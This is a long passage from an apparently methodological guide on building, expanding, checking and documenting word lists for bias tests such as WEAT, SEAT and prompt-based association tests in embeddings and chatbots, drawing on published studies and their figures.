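Selecting words by their corpus counts avoids the rare and missing words that neighbour expansion can bring in, because every selected word is common in the text under study. However, it also selects some words only because of quirks in that text. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) extracted candidate gender words from a hate-speech dataset. The male candidates included *tomorrow*, *health* and *moment*, and the female candidates included *almost*, *movie* and *taking*. A larger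 corpus would remove some of these words, but people would still have to check the rest.

### Dictionaries and word networks

Dictionaries link words by meaning instead of context. Di Natale and Garcia based their expansion method, LEXpander, on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. For instance, Ancient Greek used *pharmakon* for both medicine and poison. LEXpander builds a network of nearly 28,000 words from bilingual dictionaries, linking two concepts if at least two languages use the same word for both. It then adds to the list every word directly linked to a seed word.

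The next table extends the earlier comparison, in which each method started from 30 per cent of a LIWC word list and searched for the rest. Precision is the share of added words that were on the original list, and recall is the share of the missing words that the method found.

| Method | Precision, English | Recall, English | Precision, German | Recall, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXpander | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
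| WordNet (OdeNet in German) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| fastText, around each seed word | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| fastText, around the sum | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

These precision figures are too low because LIWC omits many words that fit its categories. Human judges accepted 64 per cent of LEXpander's negative emotion words and 43 per cent of its positive ones, about the same as for WordNet. LEXpander's advantage is that it finds about twice as many of the missing words as WordNet does.

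LEXpander's advantage over fastText may not hold for bias tests. With only 10 per cent of the words as seeds, both fastText searches had a slightly better balance of precision and recall than LEXpander. Ten per cent of an average LIWC list is about 42 words, and WEAT lists are often even shorter, at eight words.

Di Natale and Garcia also combined the lists from all five methods. The words that every method found had a precision of 0.75, but there were so few that recall rounded to zero. They report a recall of 0.04 for the union of the lists and conclude that combining methods doesn't help. The recall figure must be an error, since the union includes all of fastText's words and fastText alone had a recall of 0.34 on the same task. List builders can still use agreement between methods to decide which candidates to check first.

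A word network doesn't depend on the embedding under test, so the bias being measured can't influence the search. But like a thesaurus, it has gaps in names and new terms, and it can link opposites, as the Greek example shows. Requiring each link to appear in a second language removes many accidental links, but not those that several languages share. For specialised communities with unusual vocabulary, Di Natale and Garcia recommend embeddings instead.

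Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, added a way to decide when a list is long enough. They started with words from psychological research on stereotypes, such as *sociable* and *unsociable*, and asked Americans to describe social groups in their own words. These seed words covered only 20 per cent of the answers. The researchers then added related words from WordNet in repeated rounds until coverage exceeded 80 per cent. If the same answers were used to guide the additions and to measure coverage, a new set of answers would probably give a lower figure.

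They also kept opposites, and each word has a label for its direction, so *friendly* counts as high sociability and *unfriendly* as low. A builder who needs two opposing attribute sets could expand both at once this way.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can propose words for almost any group, including groups with no published list. Görge and colleagues turned their six criteria for group words, such as the bans on stereotypes and personal names described earlier, into instructions for a model. Their procedure has four steps:

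1. Give the model the criteria with good and bad examples, and ask for 300 words per group. Do this 15 times and merge the results. Use further prompts to add missing counterparts and plurals.
2. Count how often each word occurs in a large text collection and drop words that never occur.
3. Keep the most frequent words, or the words that the model proposed first.
4. Have a person check the remaining words against the criteria.

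For gender, they compared the results with the published list that they had cut to 171 pairs.

| List | Female words | Male words | Share of the published list covered (female, male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, all runs | 589 | 426 | 53%, 54% |
| GPT-4.1, all runs | 1,154 | 1,358 | 80%, 84% |
| GPT-4.1, after selection and checking | 142 | 142 | 56%, 56% |

The final list covers much less of the published one, partly because Görge and colleagues kept only frequent words. This suits their purpose of counting mentions, and their measure of the imbalance between men and women hardly changed when they added words beyond the 30 most frequent per group. A WEAT score weights all words equally, so it may keep changing as many more words are added.

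Sorting by frequency did not work for religion. The most frequent proposal for Christianity was the ambiguous word *community*, while *protestant* ranked lower. Görge and colleagues therefore used the first 100 words that GPT-4.1 proposed for each religion and age group. The person checking them kept 75 words for Islam, 53 for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism. For age, the checker kept 83 words for young people and 81 for old people, but 19 for middle-aged people, because most of the words proposed for that group also fit other ages.

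The model didn't reliably follow the criteria. It proposed *respected* for old people and *learner* for young people, although the instructions ruled out such associations. A person can easily remove these words, but it's harder to correct a bias in which words the model proposes first. If a model is asked to list sciences and starts with those most associated with men, the list may lean male even if every word on it is correct. This is more likely if the words are kept in the model's order than if they are sorted by frequency.

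Models do have such associations. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) calculated WEAT effect sizes from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for four gender stereotypes, including those linking women with art and men with science. The averages were 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, compared with 0.66 in earlier research on text written by people. The effects came mainly from stronger associations for women, so lists of female words may need the closest checking.

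To reduce this risk, the builder can ask for each list separately and not mention the bias test. A request for "words for scientific subjects" is less likely to produce words chosen for their gender associations than a request for science words to compare with male and female words. Using models from different companies also helps, though they may share stereotypes from similar training text. It is also best not to test an embedding with lists generated by a related model.

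Language models can now produce large vocabularies cheaply. The small model gpt-5-nano produced *OpenGloss* (2025), a dictionary and word network with 150,101 entries, in 96 hours for less than $1,000. About half of the entries came from a standard American word list, and the rest came from repeated expansion to synonyms, broader terms and specialist vocabulary. Another model ran the automated quality checks, so mistakes or stereotypes that both models share could remain.

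*ReLTEx* (2026) tests a way of adding concepts to a taxonomy, a tree that arranges concepts from general to specific. The researchers hid some known entries and had models propose additions. Three human judges consistently rated the additions highly for fitting their place in the tree and not repeating existing entries. DeepSeek-R1's additions were good even though it recovered fewer of the hidden entries, so a list of good words can still have gaps. List builders can run the same test by hiding a few seed words and checking whether the model proposes them.

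When text is too private or too large to send to a language model, researchers can have the model write a word list once and then use only the list. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* takes this approach and presents a lexicon for suicide risk. Manoj and colleagues instead wrote their bias lists by hand, although their text came from language models.

### Choosing a method

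The best method depends on what the seed list lacks. Clustering and names help find topics or groups that the builder overlooked, and corpus counts help find the vocabulary of a particular text. To add members to a known category, a word network or a language model is a better start, because neither searches the embedding under test. People still need to check the words that any of these methods produce.

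| Method | Human effort | Coverage | Typical error | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Choose seeds, check additions | Many words close to the seeds | Second senses, opposites, near-copies | Exact with the same vectors and settings |
| Clustering | Interpret and clean clusters | Whole vocabulary | Mixed topics, words picked for their bias | Can vary with the starting centres |
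| Enumeration from names | Supply names, interpret results | Unexpected groups, few words each | Cultural facts mixed with stereotypes | Can vary with the starting centres |
| Corpus counts | Sort words into themes | Common words in one text | Accidental words such as *tomorrow* | Exact counts, but sorting by hand varies |
| Word networks | Choose seeds, check additions | General vocabulary, few names or new terms | Loosely related senses | Exact with the same version |
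| Language models | Write criteria, check proposals | Almost any group or topic | Stereotyped or ambiguous words | Varies between runs and model versions |

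## Using the lists with contextual models and chatbots

Unlike GloVe and word2vec, contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so *cricket* gets one vector in a sentence about insects and another in a match report. Anyone testing such a model with a word list therefore has to choose sentences as well as words.

Contextual models read text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so they may also split a rare word into several pieces. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) report in *RPAM* that GPT-2 splits about 5 per cent of the WEAT words. The person building the test then has to combine the pieces, usually by averaging their vectors. Rare names are the most likely to be split, so a test on race may compare mostly whole names on one side with more split names on the other.

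### Template sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each list word into simple sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". These templates carry little meaning, so the sentence's vector should mainly reflect the word. SEAT then applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors instead of word vectors.

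Each template has to fit the word's part of speech, as in "They are evil" and "That can kill". The template can also show which sense of a word is meant. "This is a cricket" can only refer to the insect, although "This is a hornet" could still refer to the aircraft. Phrases also fit in templates, so a test can use terms for a group as well as names. May and colleagues found significant associations more often with names than with group terms.

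May and colleagues ran the tests on seven sentence encoders, programs that turn a sentence into a vector, and some results made little sense. The mathematics and arts test and the science and arts test have lists of the same length and concern nearly the same stereotype, but their p-values differed widely. In BERT, p was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. In GPT, an early OpenAI model, it was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. They concluded that SEAT results may not hold for other words or sentences, and suspected that the templates were less neutral than intended or that cosine similarity doesn't suit these models.

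The sentence versions produced more significant results than the word versions but usually smaller effect sizes. For example, one test compared women's and men's names with words for competence. With averaged GloVe vectors, the effect size (d) fell from 1.62 to 0.79 when sentences replaced words, yet only the sentence version remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. As in expanded lists, near-copies probably explain the additional significant results, because the permutation test counts "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as two items.

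### Averages over real sentences

The other common method takes sentences from a corpus. Ono and colleagues sampled up to 20 Wikipedia sentences for each WEAT word, averaged the vectors for the word's pieces within each sentence, and then averaged across sentences. They chose 20 because earlier work had found bias results fairly stable between 20 and 100 sentences. A name that occurs in only three sentences gets a vector based on those three, so a study should report how many sentences it used for each word.

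Averaging a word's vectors over sampled sentences mixes its senses in the proportions found in the sample. But the list's builder can read the sentences and delete those that use the wrong sense of a word such as "cricket", which the user of a static embedding can't do. The average also reflects the sentences' subject matter, such as crime if most of the sentences containing a certain name are about it, whereas a template shows what the model associates with the name alone. The choice between real sentences and templates depends on which of these the researcher wants to measure.

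### Vectors in a narrow cone

Both methods compare vectors by cosine, and in many contextual models nearly all vectors point the same way. Researchers call this anisotropy and describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. Ono and colleagues found that the average cosine between random vectors was 0.821 in BERT, 0.954 in RoBERTa, a model based on BERT, and 0.997 in GPT-2.

Crowding alone would do no harm. Suppose that every vector consists of one shared part and a part of its own at right angles to it, and that all the own parts are equally long. If c is the average cosine and r is the cosine between two words' own parts, then

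cos(x, y) = c + (1 − c) · r

With GPT-2's c of 0.997, two words with r = 0.5 have a cosine of 0.9985, and two with r = 0 have a cosine of 0.997. The differences between cosines become tiny, but the order of the neighbours and the value of d stay the same.

A nearest-neighbour search can rank an unrelated word above a related one when the words' own parts differ in length. Suppose the shared part has length 10 and the seed word's own part has length 1. A related candidate with an own part of length 1 and r = 0.3 has a cosine of 0.9931 with the seed. An unrelated candidate with an own part of length 0.4 and r = 0 has a cosine of 0.9942, so the search picks the unrelated word. Words with short own parts are close to every other word, which makes them hubs.

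A few directions with very large variance can also outweigh hundreds of others in the cosine. If this affects one target set more than the other, d can move up or down.

### Whitening and the ten tests

Ono and colleagues corrected the vectors with a method called ZCA whitening. It subtracts the average vector μ and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) · (x − μ)

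Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' numbers vary together. If the variance is 100 along one main direction and 0.25 along another, whitening divides the vectors' components along the first by 10 and multiplies those along the second by 2. Of all the transformations that equalise the variance, ZCA moves the vectors least on average. Ono and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 samples per model, and after whitening the average cosine was 0.04 or lower in all seven models.

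The ten original tests were run before and after whitening. The table shows the effect sizes for science and arts and the number of tests that gained or lost significance. The two SimCSE models are BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads out their vectors.

| Model | Average cosine before | d before, science and arts | d after, science and arts | Tests that changed significance, of 10 |
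|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 4 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | −0.54 | 0.81 | 5 |

Of the 70 results, 22 (31 per cent) changed. Twelve lost significance, eight of them in the tests on race, and ten gained it. The count includes only results that crossed the 0.05 threshold, so GPT-2's science result counts as unchanged because p was 0.0525 after whitening, although d had reversed direction.

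The case for whitening is strongest in GPT-2. Before whitening, its vectors linked pleasant words more strongly with weapons than with musical instruments (d = −0.87). Afterwards, d was 1.05, in line with the results for people. The case is weak in word2vec, whose vectors were hardly crowded. Whitening changed their agreement with human similarity ratings only slightly, raising it on one benchmark and lowering it on another, yet d for mathematics and arts fell from 0.97 to 0.09. This drop doesn't prove that the original result was an artefact, because whitening shrinks every direction with high variance, whether it reflects a fault or a real pattern such as gender. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without whitening.

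### Searching for neighbours in a contextual model

Ono and colleagues tested bias scores and did not retrieve neighbours, but their similarity benchmarks give indirect evidence about neighbour lists. On SimLex-999, GPT-2's cosine similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.097 before whitening and 0.411 after. A neighbour search in the original vectors would therefore be close to useless, and whitening should improve it considerably.

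But 0.411 is only about the level that Mrkšić and colleagues measured for ordinary GloVe, whose neighbours of *expensive* included *cheaper*. Whitening spreads the vectors more evenly but doesn't separate synonyms from opposites. A benchmark of chosen pairs also can't show which four words, out of tens of thousands, are closest to a given word. Finding those words requires a vector for every candidate, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 20 sentences each means processing a million sentences.

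As with static embeddings, the list doesn't have to come from the model under test. The builder can expand it in a static embedding space specialised for similarity, clean it, and then find sentences for the remaining words.

### Probabilities instead of vectors

Hodel and colleagues' Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) replaces the cosines in the WEAT formulas with probabilities from the model. It inserts a target word into a sentence that begins "These words are associated:" and measures how likely the model is to continue with each attribute word. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1 across all attribute words in the test. All ten tests came out in the stereotyped direction in GPT-2 and two Mistral models. Hodel and colleagues had chosen the template partly by comparing GPT-2's results with human associations, so the GPT-2 results are less surprising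 than the Mistral ones.

With contextual models and chatbots, adding an attribute word changes the probabilities of all the others, whereas the cosine between two words doesn't depend on the rest of the list. Common words can also dominate the average. If *art* has a probability of 0.30 and *sculpture* 0.01, *art* contributes 30 times as much to the arts average.

### Giving a chatbot the list

Companies often don't release their chatbots' vectors or probabilities. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore put the word list in a prompt. The chatbot gets two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about home and half about work. It has to write one of the names after each word. With N(Julia, home) for the number of home words it gives to Julia, the score is

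bias = N(Julia, home) / [N(Julia, home) + N(Julia, work)] + N(Ben, work) / [N(Ben, home) + N(Ben, work)] − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every pairing reverses it.

The formula and the published example don't match. In the example, Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words. Bai and colleagues divide by the length of each word list, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The formula divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the test, describes the version that divides by list length. That version also works when a chatbot gives every word to the same name, while the formula would divide by zero.

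Bai and colleagues took most of their words from psychological experiments and tested eight models on 21 stereotypes. One answer from GPT-4 shows how much the choice of words matters. It assigned physics, astronomy, engineering, mathematics and geology to *boy*, but biology, chemistry and five of the seven humanities subjects to *girl*, which gives a score of 0.43. Without biology and chemistry, the same answers would score 0.71 if one divides by list length.

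They also compared the prompt scores for GPT-4 with WEAT scores from OpenAI's embedding models, because GPT-4's own vectors were not available. The correlation was 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for scores averaged by stereotype, so the two kinds of test overlap but can't replace each other.

### Changing the words in the prompt

In their supplement, Bai and colleagues repeated the tests with two rewordings of the instruction and with synonyms for the original words, which a language model apparently supplied. The averages in the last row cover all eight models and 21 stereotypes. The other rows are for GPT-4.

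| Test | Original | First rewording | Second rewording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and career | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Gender and science | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Gender and power | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Race and weapons | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| All tests and models | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The synonyms hardly change the overall average because increases in some tests cancel out decreases in others. In the career test, however, they removed most of GPT-4's bias score, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two word lists don't overlap. In all four tests, the synonyms changed the score more than either rewording of the instruction did. A researcher who varies only the instruction will therefore miss the larger source of variation.

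The labels for the groups matter even more. Across all models, the average was 0.71 when the chatbot had to choose between the words *black* and *white*, and −0.03 when it chose between surnames meant to stand for Black and white Americans, such as *Johnson* and *Miller*. Since both groups share many common surnames, the −0.03 may only show that the names failed to indicate race. The 0.71 may be too high, because *black* and *white* are also colours long associated with bad and good.

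*Aligned but Blind* (2025) includes prompts that could help show whether a model's associations with *black* and *white* concern race or colour. One uses the two words without comment, another tells the model to treat them purely as colours, and a third replaces them with first names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake*. If the first two prompts gave the same score, the first would be poor evidence of racial bias.

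Extreme scores also need checking. GPT-4 scored exactly −1 on the test with Arab names in all 50 repetitions, after scoring 0.56 in a pilot study. The highest scores in the supplement are 0.998 rather than 1, so the code probably adds a small constant to the denominators. If it does, the program would also return −1 when it found none of the names in an answer. Researchers who keep the raw answers can tell a reversed stereotype from a failure to read the output.

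### A test with Dutch street words

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) used the prompt test to study attitudes to Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch popular with young people in cities. It borrows words from languages such as Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname. The chatbots had to assign Straattaal words such as *doekoe* (money) and *osso* (house), and their standard Dutch equivalents, to a name like Mohamed or a name like Martijn.

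To choose the words, the researchers asked models to paraphrase Straattaal terms and kept the 75 terms with the most correct answers. They then tested seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

All seven averages differ significantly from zero, even Qwen's. But the published statistics imply roughly 1,000 or more scored answers per model, all about the same words. The p-values therefore show that the models would answer these prompts similarly again, not that the results would hold for other Straattaal words.

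Scores rose by 0.36 on average when the prompt named the two language varieties and the two backgrounds. Scores fell by 0.08 when Oldenhof and colleagues counted only the Straattaal words that a model had paraphrased correctly, so unfamiliar words had raised the bias score slightly. This may be because models matched words that didn't look Dutch with names that didn't look Dutch.

The researchers also gave a shorter version of the task to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of 160 completed tests, people assigned every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background. They seem to have noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them accordingly, so Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that the task measures automatic associations. A score near 1 also partly reflects Straattaal's origins among migrants and their children, so it doesn't by itself show that a model is biased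 against them.

### Which list problems carry over

A second meaning can still make a word unsuitable for a list, though context now helps. The weapons list in *Aligned but Blind* includes *club* and *mace*, which a chatbot will probably treat as weapons when they appear beside *rifle* and *sword*. A static embedding can't use this context. Context helps less with labels such as *black* and *white*, which can refer to race or color.

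Word frequency also matters for prompt scores, which don't depend on vector length, because models have less training data for rare words and that data may come from unusual contexts. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) prompted seven models to link positive and negative words with *transgender* or *cisgender*. In English and Spanish, most results paired the negative words with *transgender*. But *cisgender* is much rarer and appears mainly in discussions of gender, so the two labels differ in frequency and context as well as in the group they name.

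Coverage is harder to check with a chatbot, because it will assign a name even to a word it can't define, whereas looking up a word that has no vector in a static embedding produces an error. Asking for a paraphrase first, as Oldenhof and colleagues did, reveals such words. A list that leaves out biology, or contains only formal words, represents its concept just as badly in a prompt as in WEAT.

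Cosine cut-offs, hubs and anisotropy don't affect a prompt score, so whitening is irrelevant there. They can still affect which words are on the list if the builder used a nearest-neighbour search. Unlike WEAT, a prompt test gives the chatbot all the words at once, so an added word can change its answers about the others. A builder who expands a list for a prompt test should therefore also run the list in small random batches, or one word at a time, and compare the scores.

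## Checking and documenting a list

Before relying on a score, the builder can run seven checks on the cleaned list. They start with the cheapest.

1. Count how often each word occurs in the training text. The warning sign is a word with no vector or only a handful of occurrences.
2. Compare the counts of opposing sets. As a rule of thumb, be suspicious if the typical word in one set is more than ten times as common as in the other.
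3. Leave out each word in turn and recalculate. One word should not change the result far more than the others do.
4. Repeat the test with at least one list that someone else built from another source. The result is in doubt if its direction changes, or if the two lists differ by more than the effect in question.
5. Score the seed words, the added words and the full list side by side. Look for added words with no gap, or a d that rises while the gap shrinks.
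6. Resample each seed word together with its neighbours. The warning sign is an interval for the gap that includes zero.
7. Run the test on neutral control words. If they often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real one means little.

### Counts

Antoniak and Mimno dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times in their training text. Katô and Miyao, in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, dropped candidates that appeared in fewer than ten tweets. A vector based on only ten occurrences is hardly dependable. The minimum of 100 that Valentini and colleagues used for Wikipedia is safer if the text is large enough. Publishers of pretrained vectors often leave out the counts, but many of their files list words from most to least frequent, so a word's position can be used instead of its count.

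Two sets of common words can still differ widely in frequency. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) argue in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* that using at least eight words per set mitigates the weaknesses that Ethayarajh and colleagues found in WEAT. But longer sets don't balance frequencies, as WEAT's eight-word gender lists show. The builder should compare median frequencies as well as totals, because one or two pronouns can make up most of a total.

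### Leaving words out and changing lists

No single target word is responsible for the result in the worked example. Leaving out one target word at a time gives a d between 1.61 and 1.75, compared with 1.65 for the full lists. (The formula for d also works with sets of unequal size.)

If the science list contains the word that scored −0.06 instead of the one that scored 0.01, d is 1.09. Leaving that word out raises d to 1.75, while leaving out any other word gives a d between 0.91 and 1.20. The builder should check the word's sense again, but keep it if it is a good science word.

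The original list passes this check even though replacing one of its words lowers d by a third, so the builder also needs a second list for comparison. Antoniak and Mimno published their 178 seed sets, with notes on where they came from, to make such comparisons easier. The builder can use the notes to avoid comparing two lists that were both derived from WEAT, since those are not independent.

### Resampling words and texts

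To resample clusters, a program draws eight seed words at random from the eight on the list, allowing repeats, and takes each one with all its neighbours. It does the same for the opposing set, calculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of these gaps.

Resampling single words instead of whole clusters would make the result look too precise because of the design effect. In the earlier example of four science seed words with one neighbour each, treating the eight words as independent gives a standard error of 0.0061 for the mean score, while treating the four pairs as units gives 0.0085. With few seed words, even the cluster method underestimates the error, by about 6 per cent for eight clusters.

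This interval accounts for the choice of words but not the choice of texts. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), an early version of the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, proposes retraining the embedding on 20 random resamples of the texts and using the second-lowest and second-highest scores as a 90 per cent interval. On average, those two scores enclose only about 81 per cent of the distribution, while the lowest and highest enclose much closer to 90 per cent.

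### Control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used two control lists. The one with ordinary words for people is especially useful, because such words may lie close together in an embedding even when no stereotype is involved. For example, the words nearest to *priest* came from this list, not from any of the religious stereotypes.

Control words can also show whether an attempt to remove bias has gone too far. In the Reddit embedding, 56 per cent of the pairings between religious words and unrelated words had a cosine within 0.14 of zero, compared with 35 per cent for a religion's own stereotypes and 43 per cent for other religions' stereotypes. After debiasing, the figures were 59 per cent for unrelated words and 63 per cent for both kinds of stereotype. The stereotypes had been closer to the religious words than the control words were, but were now slightly further away.

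For WEAT, the control lists should be as coherent as the real lists. The scores of eight random words largely cancel out, so their average is usually near zero, but eight weather words are similar to each other and may all score in the same direction for some trivial reason. The builder can therefore collect several ordinary topics, such as weather, kitchen tools and furniture, and calculate the gap between each pair. If many of these gaps are as large as the one between science and arts, the science result is unremarkable for that embedding.

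### Agreement with human ratings

A list can pass all seven checks and still measure the wrong thing. Human ratings of other words can test for this. *The Geometry of Culture* built its scales from ten pairs of words for gender, eight for class and six for race. The table shows how those scales correlate with survey ratings of 59 words.

| Embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
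| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, books | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The gender pairs work well everywhere, but how well the race pairs work depends heavily on the embedding. The 0.17 may be due to the book text being all in lower case, which merged *Black* with *black* and left only four of the six race pairs.

A scale can correlate well with people's ratings overall and still fail on the words a study is about. In the Google News embedding, the race scale's overall correlation with people's ratings was 0.70. The researchers also took each pair of words of the same kind that people had rated significantly differently, and checked whether the scale put them in the same order. It did so for 100 per cent of the pairs of first names but only 36 per cent of the pairs of occupations, which is worse than guessing. Anyone who wants to measure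 racial associations of occupations should therefore check the list against ratings of occupations.

Small surveys also can't show which of two similar lists is better. The eight class pairs gave a correlation of 0.60 in the book embedding, while the later version of the study reports 0.53 for 42 pairs in an embedding trained on books. With the 56 available words, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.40 to 0.75, so these figures don't show that the shorter list was better.

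For pleasant and unpleasant words, Toney-Wails and Caliskan provide a ready-made test called ValNorm:

1. Take a set of words that people have rated for pleasantness.
2. Use the pleasant words as attribute set A and the unpleasant words as B.
3. Give each rated word w the score [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together.
4. Correlate these scores with the human ratings.

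With WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, scores from seven English embeddings correlated with human ratings of 399 words at between 0.82 and 0.88. Three sets of human ratings, collected in different years, correlated with each other at 0.97 or more, so there is some room for improvement. Someone expanding a list can run this test with the original and expanded versions to see which correlates better with human ratings.

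WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words come from the same 1986 study as the 399 ratings, so up to 50 of them may also be among the rated words. A pleasant word has a cosine of 1 with itself, which adds about 0.03 to its mean similarity to the pleasant set if its other cosines are around 0.2. The overlap is too small to explain a correlation of 0.88, but a longer list could overlap more and gain an unfair advantage. The builder should therefore remove the words of both lists from the ratings before comparing them.

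A list can get a high ValNorm score and still measure hardship instead of dislike, because people surely rate *jail* and *poverty* as unpleasant too.

### Agreement with behaviour

Many researchers care about embeddings because other programs use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in two applications. One was coreference resolution, in which a program decides whom a pronoun refers to. The program is biased if it does better on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", than on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender swapped. The other was hate speech detection, where they compared a program's performance on tweets about different groups.

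They made each embedding more or less biased in two ways. One was to delete some of the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text. The other was to use Attract-Repel to move words such as *she* and *housekeeper* farther apart or closer together. For every version, they calculated WEAT and retrained the application.

No positive correlation held across all conditions. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no overall positive correlation for gender or migrants. The researchers advise developers to test the application itself, but still consider WEAT a good descriptive tool for studying human texts.

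The word lists are one possible explanation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered the coreference task as close a match to WEAT as possible, because both involve careers. But WEAT's career list consists of words such as *salary*, *office* and *corporation*, while the coreference sentences are about physicians and secretaries. Expanding the lists is a less likely explanation, because when the team shifted the bias with the original WEAT words instead, the trends were similar but weaker.

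Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with words taken from the application tests. For coreference resolution, they used the stereotypically male and female occupations in the test sentences as target sets, and *he*, *him*, *she* and *her* as attribute words. They created 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the application's bias across both embedding algorithms and three performance measures.

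| Application | Words from the application test | WEAT's own lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The measuring list may not explain the whole difference between the columns in the first row, because Katô and Miyao also used different words to shift the bias. In the first column, they shifted it with the occupations and their neighbours. In the second, they used expanded WEAT lists, which may have left the bias of the occupations almost unchanged and given WEAT little to predict. Isolating the effect of the measuring list would require shifting the bias with the occupations and measuring it with WEAT's lists, and then doing the reverse.

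Word choice could therefore account for much of the disagreement about coreference resolution, but not for the hate speech results, where matched words barely helped. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in kind. A coreference program has to link an occupation to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hate speech. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero didn't guarantee fairness, because the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still about 0.1 higher on the stereotyped sentences.

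RPAM, the probability-based metric from 2026, has done better, but on an easier question. Hodel and colleagues compared its scores with the text the same language models generated.

| Model and task | Measure | Agreement with RPAM | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct rates the pleasantness of 398 words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B classifies 804 film-review phrases | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
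| GPT-2, trained for the task, classifies 856 phrases | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Human ratings predicted the models' answers at least as well as RPAM did in all three tasks, so a metric could do well here just by capturing what words ordinarily mean. Most of the words and phrases had nothing to do with social groups, so the results don't show that a high RPAM score for race or gender predicts unfair treatment. Hodel and colleagues used the same words or phrases for the metric and the task, and they did not evaluate the word lists. Their success fits the idea that using the same words in both helps, but they also changed the metric, the models and the task, so it can't settle the earlier disagreement.

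A builder who wants to predict how an application behaves should take the words from that application and then test the application anyway.

### What to publish

While collecting seed sets, Antoniak and Mimno found lists buried in program code and contradictory versions of the same project's lists. For one paper, they couldn't find the full list at all. For several others, they couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment. To prevent this, a builder should publish:

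- the definition of each concept and the reasons for choosing the words
- the source of every seed word
- the full seed lists and expanded lists, in a data file, with a label that links each list to its experiments
- the words without vectors and the words removed by hand, with the reason for each removal
- the embedding used for the search, including its version, training text and treatment of capital letters
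- k, any similarity cut-off and the number of rounds
- the code and the results of the checks

If a list contains slurs, Antoniak and Mimno suggest adding a content warning or leaving the words out of the paper itself, but the full list should still be available.

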